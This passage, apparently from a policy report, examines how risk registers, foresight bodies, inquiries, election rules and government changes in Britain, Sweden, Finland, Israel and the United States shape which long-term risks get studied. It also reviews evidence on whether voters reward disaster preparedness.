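Letting committees choose some of their own subjects might therefore have drawn attention to a coronavirus pandemic, but it would not have produced the testing system that the exercises had shown was needed. Oliver Letwin, the minister who oversaw resilience planning for part of this period, later thought he should have asked whether the experts were asking the right questions. He said that a minister without scientific training can do that, and that "perhaps only an amateur" can.

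### Risk registers and the time they cover

A national risk register gives someone the job of thinking about dangers that no department has asked about. Britain had two classified assessments until officials merged them in 2019. One covered domestic emergencies over five years, and the other covered national security over twenty. Officials generally put infectious diseases in the five-year assessment. They have also published a less detailed register since 2008.

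A longer horizon would not have solved every problem. Even a twenty-year assessment made in 1965 would have stopped fifteen years short of Revelle's forecast for 2000. Listing a danger in a register can get it noticed, but the preparations still need funding. Influenza stayed at the top of the British list for over a decade without ministers fixing the weaknesses that the exercises had found.

The House of Lords committee report *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) found that Britain's official risk assessment failed to account for long-term risks or for disasters that set off others, and was biased against unlikely events with very severe effects. The committee noted that prevention costs far less than response, but that governments have little incentive to pay for it. It recommended that Britain rely less on forecasting individual disasters and more on a general ability to withstand them.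 The committee's chair, Lord Arbuthnot, opened a debate on the report in the House of Lords (2023) by recalling an official forecast that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people, whereas some 211,000 had died by then.

In the *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), UK ministers accepted "the spirit" of the peers' findings. That year's national assessment included broader scenarios for pandemics and new diseases. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which the government had asked to review its methods, had recommended a range of scenarios for every risk and less emphasis on likelihood. Hallett welcomed the change but found in 2024 that the government had not clearly explained how it would carry out the rest of the academy's advice. A five-year horizon also remains common, and the public health agency UKHSA used one for its first assessment of threats to the nation's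 health.

In July 2025 the UK government published a separate assessment of slow-moving dangers, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. It lists 26, including climate change, an ageing population, the loss of plant and animal species, and drug-resistant infections. The government decided that the usual scores for probability and impact did not suit problems that persist and affect one another, so it combined published evidence with workshops on possible futures. The analysis also includes an exercise that organisations can use to plan for the next twenty years or more.

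This puts long-range issues in front of officials without waiting for a department to ask about each one. But the document warns that the responses it describes may not be current government policy, so it commits ministers to very little. The government left out its analysis of end-to-end encryption, one of the 26 risks, because its review was not finished. Ministers plan to publish a new edition before the end of the current Parliament, which would let outsiders check what has changed.

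### Foresight units and parliaments

Some governments employ teams to study the distant future. In 2004 the British government's foresight programme published *Future Flooding*, which looked between 30 and 100 years ahead. It found that climate change and new building could raise the annual cost of flood damage from about £1 billion to as much as £21 billion by the 2080s. The environment department drew on the study in a new long-term flood strategy. The department was already responsible for flood defences and had a budget for them, so the findings reached people who could use them. If no department is responsible for a problem, a study of it has no such obvious reader.

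Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 to consider long-range issues, and made it permanent in 2000. Once in each parliamentary term, the government sends parliament a report on the country's long-term prospects, and the committee's 17 members, all members of parliament, prepare the reply. Ministers therefore have to discuss distant problems even if no department wants to raise them. The committee also chooses its own subjects, such as the effects of new technologies. It rarely handles legislation and cannot block it, so it depends on persuading other politicians.

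Israel's parliament, the Knesset, went further in 2001 by creating a Commission for Future Generations. Its only commissioner, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, could demand information from public bodies and give opinions on bills that might affect people not yet born. He could also ask for time to prepare those opinions, which in practice let him delay bills. Some politicians came to think he had too much power to interfere and that his office cost too much. The Knesset did not replace him when his term ended in 2006, and it abolished the post in 2010.

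The Finnish committee may have lasted partly because it has little power over other politicians, and partly because its members are politicians, so parliament did not have to accept interference from an outsider. Two cases are too few to show which reason mattered more, but Israel's experience suggests that an office able to slow legislation needs strong allies among legislators.

### Wrong forecasts and scarce attention

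Martin Rees, an astronomer and former president of the Royal Society, sat on the Lords committee that examined extreme risks. In his books *On the Future* (2018) and *If Science Is to Save Us* (2022), he argues that advisers have limited influence over long-term problems because politicians concentrate on urgent matters and the next election. He does not think better advice to ministers will be enough, so he wants scientists to speak to the public as well, both directly and through well-known figures such as the broadcaster David Attenborough, so that politicians hear about long-term dangers from voters.

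Rees's argument assumes that scientists know which distant dangers deserve attention, and they have often been wrong. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but famine on that scale did not happen. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts by experts on politics and economics, and found that their accuracy fell towards chance when they looked about five years ahead. A government that acted on every alarming prediction would waste money, and might make people less willing to listen to the next warning.

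Even the 1965 warning was less convincing then than it looks now. Revelle's group admitted that it could not usefully predict the size or nature of any change in climate. It also reported that the world had cooled slightly between 1940 and 1960, although over 40 per cent of the rise in carbon dioxide from fossil fuels had happened in those years. A cautious president had good reason to pay for more measurements before trying to change how the country produced its energy.

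Officials and advisers also have limited attention. The British Cabinet Office had to change its priorities for at least 32 emergencies after 2009. Hammond's officials could not have planned in detail for every possible disease, and a committee that tried to study all 26 of Britain's chronic risks would study none of them well.

These objections are strongest against predictions of what people will do and when. Charney's group estimated what would happen if carbon dioxide doubled, which depends on physics, and did not try to predict how much fuel the world would burn. Its answer has lasted. The health department's figure for influenza came from counting past pandemics, so it did not depend on predicting a date.

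Governments can also prepare without knowing which disaster will come. Patrick Vallance told the inquiry that nobody could prepare a specific response to every eventuality, but that some general capabilities are useful in many of them. The capacity for mass testing and contact tracing, for example, would have helped against a new coronavirus even if every official had expected influenza.

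## How elections and changes of government affect what gets studied

Elections can affect what governments study in four ways. Ministers may appoint a body to put off an awkward decision or to deflect blame. They may write its instructions so tightly that the wording settles much of what it can conclude. Official rules may keep its findings private until after the vote. A new government may close a body that its predecessor relied on, or replace its members. Political scientists have counted large numbers of appointments and instructions, but the evidence on publication and closure comes mostly from single cases.

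### The timing of inquiries

British politicians and journalists often accuse ministers of using an inquiry to kick a problem into the "long grass". They mean that a minister under attack announces an investigation, declines to comment until it ends, and waits for the public to lose interest. A Swedish government might similarly appoint a commission of inquiry shortly before an election to keep a difficult subject out of the campaign, or to appear to be acting on a promise it has not kept.

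Sweden appoints so many commissions that researchers can test this. Dahlström, Lundberg and Pronin (2019), in *Det statliga kommittéväsendets förändring 1990–2016*, gathered reports that made proposals or explicit recommendations from 2,086 commissions appointed from 1990 to 2016, with 23,373 members. They left out inquiries into disasters and scandals, and expert reports without recommendations. Their total was about 16 per cent below the government's own count for the years when they could compare the two, but both sources showed the same patterns.

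If governments used commissions to win elections, appointments should rise or fall at the same point in each term. Dahlström and his colleagues tested this in Sweden by averaging the number of new commissions for each month of the term across the five full terms between 1994 and 2014. One peak, of about twelve commissions, came in the June before the September election. But June was the busiest month on average over the whole period, and the June after an election was about as busy as the June before the next one. They therefore attributed the peak to the normal rhythm of government work. *Conflict-resolvers or tools of electoral struggle?*, an English version of the study by Dahlström, Lundberg and Pronin, also concluded that commissions do not appear to be tactical electoral tools.

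Their test would detect a general tendency to appoint more commissions before elections, but it could easily miss a few important cases. It gives a commission on a technical point of company law the same weight as one on nuclear power, so a government could use a commission to put off one highly controversial subject without changing the average. It also measures when commissions start, not when they are due to report. Half of them took more than about 15 months, so a commission that ministers appoint in the last year of a term will usually report after the election, whatever their motive. A minister who wants to avoid a subject only has to assign it to one of that year's commissions.

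Other political conditions seem to matter more than the electoral calendar. *The politics of policy inquiry commissions* (Hesstvedt and Christiansen, 2021), a study of more than 2,000 appointments in Denmark and Norway between 1971 and 2017, found that minority, coalition and left-leaning governments were more likely to appoint commissions. A minority government needs other parties' votes to pass a law, so it has a political reason, other than avoiding the subject, to find out early what they will accept.

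The British evidence more strongly supports the suspicion of self-interest. A public inquiry in Britain is a temporary, independent investigation of a past event, such as a rail crash or a scandal, and ministers usually decide whether to hold one. Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2010), in *Reflection in the Shadow of Blame*, compared crises that led to an inquiry with a random sample drawn from 620 that did not. Only about 7 per cent of the crises led to an inquiry. He found that short-term efforts to avoid blame strongly influenced the decision, along with media attention and the government's popularity.

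Appointing an inquiry does not necessarily work as a delaying tactic. Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2007), in *Scything the grass*, had earlier counted newspaper articles about 40 British events between 1984 and 2003. Ministers appointed a public inquiry into 18 of them, including the Zeebrugge ferry disaster and the Dunblane school shooting. Coverage seemed to fall faster after ministers announced an inquiry, but inquiries tended to follow the biggest stories, which lose the most coverage in their first two or three weeks anyway. The difference disappeared when he compared events that had started with similar coverage.

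That result covers only the first eight weeks, and an inquiry can put off a subject for years. It also measures the amount of coverage, not its content. Reporters might write just as much about a disaster but stop asking whether the minister should resign. Sulitzeanu-Kenan's experiment, *If They Get It Right* (2006), found no support for the related claim that appointing an inquiry persuades people that ministers could not have been personally involved. A later review, *Blame Avoidance and Crisis Inquiries* (2020), still reported no evidence that appointing an inquiry reduces media coverage. Ministers have another reason to hesitate. According to the review, people trust an inquiry for its independence while it is at work, but judge it by its findings once it reports.

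The Swedish and British findings conflict less than they seem to, because they cover different kinds of inquiry. Dahlström and his colleagues excluded investigations of disasters, and Sulitzeanu-Kenan excluded bodies whose main job was to advise on future policy. According to a report on Scandinavian inquiries published by the Scottish Parliament, only 16 or 17 of 3,010 Swedish inquiries resembled the British kind. Ministers have more to fear from a judge's inquiry into a train crash, which may find someone in their department at fault, than from a commission's advice on how to reform planning law.

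A change of government can remove ministers' fear that an inquiry will blame them. Sulitzeanu-Kenan excluded inquiries into events under a different party's government, assuming that ministers appoint those to claim credit rather than to avoid blame. Within months of taking office in 1997, the Labour government appointed Lord Phillips to investigate BSE over a period that ended while the Conservatives were still in power. His report was valuable, and Labour ministers had less to lose from it than their predecessors would have had.

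### Who serves on Swedish commissions and who instructs them

The membership of Swedish commissions has changed much more than their timing. For most of the twentieth century, about half were parliamentary commissions, whose members included politicians from several parties. That share had fallen below 20 per cent by 1990 and to about 3 per cent by 2016. Special investigators, individuals appointed by the government, led about 90 per cent of inquiries in 2016. They can still call on experts and consult politicians in a reference group, and a few inquiries included MPs in this way.

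| | 1990 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians, as a share of all members | 12 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Civil servants, as a share of all members | 48 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Commissions with at least one formal reservation | 24 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Commissions with at least one separate statement | 42 per cent | 27 per cent |

Researchers made up about 5 per cent of commission members in 2016, although the study probably understates their role because it leaves out purely expert reports. In *The Dramatic Decline of Parliamentary Commissions* (2019), a press release from SNS, the research institute that published the study, Dahlström described the change as a "bureaucratization" of the commissions.

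Losing the politicians matters most when governments change. Opposition members who helped write a proposal have a reason to keep it if they win the next election. They also learn, before anyone has taken a public position, what the other parties could accept. Dahlström and his colleagues warn that without the politicians, the argument moves to the consultation and the parliamentary debate, where there is less time for careful analysis.

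The fall in recorded dissent is harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that commissions may have fewer politicians to disagree, or may have become better at reaching agreement. Part of the fall must also come from the change in form, because a reservation records a member's disagreement with the other members' conclusions, and a special investigator has no other members. Experts attached to the inquiry can still add separate statements, which may be why the number of these statements has fallen less.

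The Swedish government's main formal control over a commission is the directive, as a mandate is called in Sweden. Government Offices of Sweden's *Committees* describes directives as laid down by the government, but in practice the ministry responsible for the subject usually writes them. Ministers can issue further directives during the work to add to, change or withdraw the task.

Commissions that began in 1990 received an average of 1.1 directives. The average peaked at 1.8 for those that began in 2006 and was 1.4 for those that began in 2016. Every commission gets at least one, so ministers issued one extra directive for every ten commissions in the 1990 group, eight in the 2006 group and four in the 2016 group. Dahlström and his colleagues conclude that governments steer commissions somewhat more actively than before. They did not measure how specific the directives were, or how often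 ministers contacted commissions informally. An extra directive might forbid a commission to consider a tax or just give it another three months. The average time a commission took stayed between 14 and 20 months, so there is no sign that governments tightened control by rushing the work.

A minister who directs a commission cannot be sure of getting the result they want. Holmgren and Dahlström (2024), in *Parliamentary Control of Ministerial Policymaking*, followed 4,489 Swedish commissions appointed between 1975 and 2022 and searched every government bill for references to them. They used party manifestos to place each minister's party on a left-right scale and measured its distance from the party of parliament's median member, who has half the chamber on either side.

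Bills were less likely to cite a minister's commissions when the minister stood far from that middle point. When the two positions matched, bills cited about half of the minister's commissions within ten years. The share was about 40 per cent at a distance of two standard deviations (a measure of how widely the positions usually varied) and about 30 per cent at four. The researchers compared commissions only with others by the same minister, so a minister's skill or seniority cannot explain the gap. Much of the variation in distance came from elections, because a commission appointed under one parliament often reports to another.

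A published report with detailed legal reasoning can stay in use through several changes of government. In 1978 the minister Birgit Friggebo, a Liberal, appointed a commission on planning and building law, which produced a 900-page report the next year. A Social Democratic government based a new planning law on it in the mid-1980s. Ministers still cited the report in a bill some forty years after it appeared, though a citation does not show that a government followed the advice.

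The two Swedish studies reach different conclusions about ministers' power, but both can be right because they measure different things. Dahlström and his colleagues use the number of directives, which shows how closely ministers manage an inquiry, and see governments exerting more control over commissions. Holmgren and Dahlström use the number of citations, which shows what becomes of an inquiry's proposals, and conclude that ministers have less freedom over policy than many scholars think. Holmgren and Dahlström cannot tell whether the cabinet blocks unwelcome proposals or the minister drops them first. Their data also cannot include commissions that a minister never appointed because parliament would have rejected the likely proposals. If ministers often think ahead in this way, an election result limits which questions get studied as well as which answers become law.

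### British restrictions before an election

Before a general election, the Cabinet Office tells British officials to avoid announcements that could influence the vote or appear to. The official name for these weeks, long known as "purdah", is now the pre-election period. Ministers stay in office and essential business continues, but departments put off most new publications and campaigns, and advisory bodies normally have to delay their reports too.

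The restrictions are meant to stop a governing party from using public money and official authority in its campaign. A scientific report published a week before the vote might look like an official verdict on one party's plans, and the winners might no longer trust the advisers. But the restrictions may also keep voters from seeing evidence about a government's record before they vote.

The Climate Change Committee, which advises the British government under the Climate Change Act 2008, reports to Parliament every year on progress in cutting emissions. It published its 2022 and 2023 reports in the last days of June, but its 2024 report came out on 18 July, two weeks after the general election of 4 July. The report found that credible plans covered only about a third of the cuts needed to meet the country's 2030 target. It assessed the record of the government that had just lost, and on the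 usual timetable voters would have had it a few days before the election.

The communication rules delayed the report, and so did the dissolution of Parliament at the end of May, which left nobody to receive it. The delay lasted about three weeks, too short to affect a policy that runs to 2030, and neither the committee nor ministers had hidden anything. But by choosing the election date, the party in office also determined which official reports would come out before the election.

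A legal duty can override pre-election restrictions. In 2016 the High Court ordered the British government to produce a new plan to reduce illegal levels of nitrogen dioxide in the air, and to publish a draft by 24 April 2017. When the prime minister called an election, ministers asked to wait until after the vote. The judge refused, ruling that an election convention could not override a legal duty and that public health was at risk. The government published the draft on 5 May, a month before polling day. An accompanying technical report showed that charging drivers of polluting vehicles to enter city centres would be the most effective measure, which was awkward for ministers because they preferred councils to try other measures first.

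Few advisory bodies have a court order to rely on, and people can be more cautious than the rules require. The Science Media Centre, a British charity that puts journalists in touch with scientists, has complained that researchers at publicly funded institutes turn down interviews during election campaigns even when no party is arguing about the subject. Officials risk little by wrongly telling a scientist to stay silent, but they may have to explain to a minister why they allowed an interview they should have stopped.

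### Two American closures

Closing an advisory body can end its advice permanently, while pre-election rules delay advice by weeks. President Dwight Eisenhower brought the President's Science Advisory Committee into the White House in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. By 1970 some of its members and consultants were openly opposing projects that President Richard Nixon supported. The physicist Richard Garwin, who had led a confidential review of a planned supersonic airliner for the White House, testified against the aircraft in Congress. Congress stopped funding it in 1971. Others criticised Nixon's missile defence system.

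In January 1973, two months after winning re-election, Nixon announced that he would abolish the White House science office, and he accepted the resignations of the committee's members. The administration said it wanted a smaller White House staff and that the departments and the National Science Foundation could now supply the advice. Many scientists thought he was punishing the committee for disloyalty. The official reason had some basis, since departments employed far more scientists than in 1957. But a department's scientists work for the official in charge of its projects, so a president may need someone else to question those projects.

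President Nixon closed the White House science office and the president's committee of outside scientists after winning a second term, so no change of party was involved. He could not stand for a third term and had little to fear from voters if the decision proved unpopular. Congress restored a White House science office by law in 1976, but a similar presidential committee returned only in 1990.

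The Office of Technology Assessment closed after a different party took control of Congress, its sponsor. Congress had created the office in 1972 to study the effects of new technologies. Unlike an ordinary advisory body, it had a permanent staff, who drew on panels of outside experts. Its founders had tried to protect it from party politics. Six senators and six members of the House, half from each party, sat on its governing board, and its reports set out policy options without choosing one. It produced about 750 studies on subjects ranging from acid rain to missile defence.

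In the 1994 elections, Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in forty years. They had promised to cut spending and started with Congress's own budget, which funded the Office of Technology Assessment. They argued that the office's reports took too long to be useful in debates, and that other agencies and the National Academies could do the work. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman and former head of a glass company, led an effort to save the office. Supporters argued that it cost only about $22 million a year and could save far more by warning Congress about bad projects. The effort failed, and the office closed in September 1995.

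Congress stopped funding the office but never repealed the law that created it, so the office still has a legal basis and a mandate but no staff. Congress's audit office began producing technology assessments in 2002, seven years after the funding ended, and has since expanded that work. This partly supports the Republicans' claim that another agency could take over.

### Dismissals and closures since 2025

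The second Trump administration has closed many science committees and replaced the members of others. On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends who should have which vaccines. American insurers generally have to cover the vaccines it recommends. Kennedy said a "clean sweep" was necessary to restore public confidence, because the members had too many links to drug companies and approved almost every vaccine put before them.

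His department gave another reason: the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024. If they had served out their terms, the new administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028, the year of the next presidential election.

An elected government has some grounds for not wanting to spend its whole term with advisers chosen by its defeated opponents. But the members' terms were staggered so that no single administration could replace the whole committee at once, and this gave no protection once a secretary was willing to remove everyone. The dismissed members replied that the committee had lost the experience it needed to judge evidence on vaccines. Other critics pointed out that members already had to declare financial interests and abstain when they had a conflict, and that declared conflicts had become much rarer since 2000.

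The new members soon changed what the committee studied. At their first meeting, in June 2025, the chair announced working groups on the combined effects of the childhood vaccine schedule and on vaccines the committee had not reviewed in more than seven years. In December the committee voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns, leaving the choice to parents and doctors if the mother had tested negative. Neither question is unreasonable in itself, but critics objected that no new evidence of harm had prompted the review and that the members had less expertise in vaccines than their predecessors. The courts are still considering whether Kennedy's appointments were lawful.

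A new government can create a body to get a second opinion, as the Energy Department did with its Climate Working Group. In 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose five researchers known for doubting mainstream assessments of climate change. In their report, published on 29 July, they argued that warming would do less economic damage than commonly believed and that drastic emissions cuts might do more harm than good. On the same day, the Environmental Protection Agency cited a draft of the report in proposing to withdraw its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The agency's climate rules for vehicles depended on that finding.

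Wright said he wanted an open debate about climate science and did not control the group's conclusions. More than 85 scientists responded with a review of over 400 pages that accused the five of using evidence selectively. Two campaigning organisations, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued the department under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires balanced membership and public meetings. The department argued that the act did not apply, and dissolved the group in September while the case continued. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled that the department had broken the law.

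The law had little practical effect because the report was already public. The Environmental Protection Agency withdrew its finding in February 2026, saying that the final decision did not rely on the group's work. Procedural rules can expose a one-sided committee, but a court may take months to apply them, and a government can usually find other grounds for what it wants to do.

Both parties had replaced scientific advisers after elections before this administration took office. In 2017 the Environmental Protection Agency barred scientists who received its research grants from serving on its advisory committees, which removed many academics. In 2021 President Joe Biden's appointee to lead the agency dismissed everyone on its two main scientific panels, saying that he had to restore their balance and independence. In January 2025 the agency dismissed their successors to undo what it called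 politicisation under Biden. Scientists who join such a panel now have reason to expect to lose their seats when the presidency changes hands, and a study that takes five years may never be finished.

The administrative case is stronger for some of the recent closures. In autumn 2025 the Energy Department replaced six committees, each advising on a field such as fusion or nuclear physics, with a single committee covering all of their fields. One committee costs less and can compare the fields when money is short. But it has room for fewer specialists in each field, so it may be slower to notice problems that only they would recognise.

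### How far the law protects British bodies

British ministers could do much of what American officials have done, according to Unchecked UK's *Public Body Vulnerabilities*, published in June 2026. Unchecked UK, which campaigns for stronger public protections, reviewed 44 scientific and evidence-gathering bodies with University College London's Policy Lab. Eleven were advisory committees, and the rest included regulators, research institutes and agencies such as the Met Office, which forecasts the weather.

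| | Other public bodies | Advisory committees |
|---|---|---|
| Number reviewed | 33 | 11 |
| Basis in law | 23 | 4 |
| Full freedom to publish findings | 19 | 9 |
| More than half of funding independent | 17 | Not assessed |
| Able to set their own priorities | 9 | 10 |
| Directly accountable to Parliament | 7 | 3 |
| Independent appointment of leaders | 4 | 3 |

The reviewers looked for ways a determined government could interfere, and marked a body as vulnerable even if one of those ways was only partly open. The figures therefore show what ministers could do, but don't measure how likely they are to do it. The figures may also make the system look weaker than it is in practice, because ministers who close a respected body can expect trouble from Parliament and the press.

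Seven of the eleven committees have no basis in law, so a government could close them without legislation. In 2011, a new coalition government closed the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which also lacked an Act of its own. A legal basis makes closure slower and more public, but it does not protect a committee's members, as David Nutt's dismissal showed.

Funding is another weak point, as it was for the Office of Technology Assessment. Sixteen of the 33 larger bodies do not get most of their funding from independent sources, so a department could shrink them without changing their mandates. The reviewers did not assess funding for advisory committees because these generally have little budget of their own. The committees therefore avoid annual disputes over money, but they depend on their departments to pay for any new research.

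Ten of the eleven committees can choose their own priorities, compared with fewer than a third of the larger bodies, which often have services to run. Ministers' requests can still take up the time members need to work on those priorities, as can happen at the Animals in Science Committee.

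## How elections affect whether long-term advice is acted on

An advisory body can choose its own subject, survive a change of government and publish a clear warning, and ministers may still do nothing. A common explanation is that elections reward politicians for dealing with problems voters can already see. Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Preventing a distant harm costs money now.
2. The benefits come later or go unnoticed, because a flood that never happens leaves nothing to see.
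3. Voters judge a government by what they have seen.
4. Politicians want to win the next election.
5. Politicians therefore neglect advice to prevent distant harm.

A minister could believe every word of the advice and still behave this way.

The claim about voters is the most disputed. Voters might fail to support prevention because they care little about the future, because they never hear about preventive measures, or because they doubt that the government will deliver them. The remedy depends on the reason. Publicity would help if voters had not heard about a flood barrier, but not if they expected the money to disappear before anyone built it.

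### An invented example

Suppose a government spends $1 on flood defences that prevent $15 of damage, spread evenly over sixty years, or 25 cents a year. The table excludes interest and assumes that voters notice only a fifth of the prevented damage.

| | After 4 years | After 20 years | After 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage prevented | $1.00 | $5.00 | $15.00 |
| Prevented damage that voters notice | $0.20 | $1.00 | $3.00 |

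At the end of a four-year term, the flood defences have only just paid for themselves, and voters have noticed 20 cents of benefit for each dollar of tax. If the government had given that dollar to a family after a flood, the family would have noticed all of it. The defences are a good investment, but like the barrier that looked wasteful over five years, they take longer than one term to show their value.

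### What voters rewarded in American elections

The best-known test of the argument uses American disaster spending. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties. They matched the results to federal spending records and a database of damage from natural disasters. They defined relief as money the government spent after a disaster, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness as money it spent beforehand, for example on flood control or earthquake planning.

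A simple comparison between counties could mislead, because a county on a hurricane coast may receive more federal money and also lean towards one party. The researchers therefore compared each county with itself at other elections and removed nationwide swings. They also allowed for disaster damage and the previous vote share of the president's party in the county. They could then estimate whether the party did better where the government had spent more in the three years before the vote.

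Voters rewarded the governing party for spending on disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points in the party's share of the county vote, or roughly one vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Government spending matched these incentives, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

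The researchers then calculated that raising preparedness spending by 1 per cent over two election cycles would cost about $6.7 million and reduce damage in the next cycle by about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. They put the total, including later savings, at about $15 for each dollar, assuming that the defences would lose 6 per cent of their effectiveness a year and discounting future savings at 4 per cent a year.

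That figure is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. The study's standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, implies a total from about $3 to $27, though even the lowest value exceeds the cost. The estimate is also an average for past projects, so the next project might save less if the government had already built the most urgent defences.

The $7.37 in savings also shows that real benefits can arrive much sooner than in the invented example, where only a fifteenth come within four years. But the researchers measured those savings in the election cycle after the spending, so a first-term president would have to win re-election before taking credit for them.

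By "myopic", Healy and Malhotra meant that voters seemed unwilling to pay for preparedness before a disaster had happened. Their results do not suggest that impatience was the cause. Relief spending in the year before an election had about the same effect on votes as relief spending over three years, and voters did not reward preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term.

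Who received the money seems to have mattered more. Relief won votes when the government paid it directly to individuals, but relief for shared needs, such as clearing debris, had no detectable effect. Nearly all preparedness money also went to shared projects. Voters may have been responding more to receiving money than to the policy, but there were too few preparedness payments to individuals to tell whether those would have won votes.

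The researchers had no measure of news coverage, so they could not tell whether voters knew about preparedness projects, but they found signs that public attention matters. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64 per cent of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control. Support reached 67 per cent in Los Angeles County, which most of the work would not directly protect.

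In New Orleans itself, public interest in flood protection faded quickly. In late 2006, 30 per cent of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of voters named flood protection as their main concern. The second survey asked for one priority instead of two, which probably explains some of the fall, but hardly all of it.

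### Whether voters want prevention

Election results cannot show whether voters disliked preparedness or had never heard of it, so Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023 for *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*. In the first survey, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention before relief and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also put prevention first.

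People sometimes agree with whatever a survey seems to favour, so the researchers looked for signs that these opinions were real. Before mentioning prevention, they asked people to write down their thoughts about disaster spending. About 30 per cent brought up prevention and 33 per cent relief. Later, on a scale from 0 to 1, support for putting prevention first averaged 0.80 among people who had read only the arguments for it, and 0.72 among those who had also read the case for relief. The equivalent figures for putting relief first were 0.61 and 0.55.

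The respondents also considered an imaginary governor seeking re-election. In some versions the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief, and in others the governor had refused. Spending on prevention increased the governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending on relief did.

This is the opposite of what Healy and Malhotra found in real elections. The most likely reason is that the survey told people what the governor had done. Real voters see relief workers on the news but may never hear that engineers have strengthened a levee, so they can want prevention without rewarding the politicians who provide it.

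Survey respondents who accept a tax rise do not have to pay it, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at votes on real spending. Since 1990, American state legislatures had put 11 measures devoted to disaster preparedness to a vote at general elections. Voters passed 82 per cent of them, compared with 75 per cent of all such referendums over a similar period. With so few measures, one more defeat would have reversed the difference. Ballot papers also state what the money is for, as the survey did, so the referendums do not show that voters would notice prevention unprompted.

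Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparing for disasters and providing relief. The median respondent gave 48 per cent to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino emphasised that this was less than half, but it is roughly eight times the share in Healy and Malhotra's figures, which show preparedness receiving about 6 per cent of combined federal spending on the two.

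Some survey respondents first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. On average, they allocated about $49 million to preparedness, compared with $44 million among those who had not read this. Support for a hypothetical dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage was nearly 5 points higher, on a 100-point scale, when the dam cost $2 million than when it cost $14 million. Living through a disaster made no clear difference to people's answers, so a government cannot count on experience alone to create demand for prevention.

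### Distrust as a cause of delay

Voters may also want a long-term benefit but doubt that they will ever get it. *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2013) describes an experiment about Social Security, the American state pension. The researchers asked people about a reform that would raise taxes slightly and trim benefits now to prevent a funding crisis. Some read that the crisis would otherwise come in five years, and others that it would come in forty.

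Support for the reform was nearly 20 per cent higher when the crisis was five years away. A longer delay reduced support only among people with little trust in government, and reduced it less when the researchers assured people that the reform would be easy to carry out. Jacobs and Matthews found little evidence that people placed a low value on the future or worried they would not live to benefit. Opponents mostly doubted that the government would keep its promise for forty years.

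The doubt is reasonable, since a later government can spend the money on something else. Jacobs and Matthews then tested ways of reassuring people, which they summarise in *Why citizens don't like paying for public goods* (2015). In one experiment, they proposed a higher fuel tax to repair roads and bridges. Support was a third higher if local governments or the Army Corps of Engineers, rather than Congress, would manage the work. Among conservatives, replacing Congress with local government doubled support.

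They also found that people were more willing to pay a tax when the law would keep the money in a separate fund for its stated purpose. Giving budget decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials did little to reassure people. An independent expert body may therefore do less to win voters' trust than its supporters expect, unless the law also protects the money.

Some elected governments do invest for the long term, so politicians' incentives and voters' distrust cannot be the whole explanation. Jacobs (2016), in *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies*, notes that democracies vary substantially in their willingness to make such investments. Since they all hold elections, something else must account for the differences.

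### What politicians believe voters want

A politician who misjudges voters may neglect prevention even if voters would reward it. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, surveyed American state legislators and the public. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, and both legislators and the public were open to spending more on preparedness. But legislators said they responded less to attentive voters' wishes on preparedness than on relief. According to the 2035 Initiative's summary of the research, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think the public cares more about relief.

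Canadian evidence links such beliefs to politicians' choices. In *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023) asked more than 1,500 local politicians what to do about a crumbling bridge. The politicians could patch it within months and gain ten years of use, or replace it, which would disrupt traffic for five years but provide a bridge that would last at least sixty.

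Most politicians chose the new bridge in all three years of the survey. Support fell by about 12 percentage points after the researchers rewrote the question to make the disruption sound worse. Politicians who thought voters focused on the short term were 16 points less likely to choose the new bridge than those who thought voters looked further ahead. The survey cannot prove that these beliefs caused the choices, since politicians who already favour quick repairs may prefer to think that voters do too.

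The date of the next election made no detectable difference. This fits the Swedish finding that governments do not generally use commissions as an electoral tactic. But the result is weak evidence about national politics, because Canadian local politicians usually win re-election and voters may forgive roadworks more readily than a tax rise. The researchers also measured the time until the election in years, so they could have missed a change in the last few weeks before the vote.

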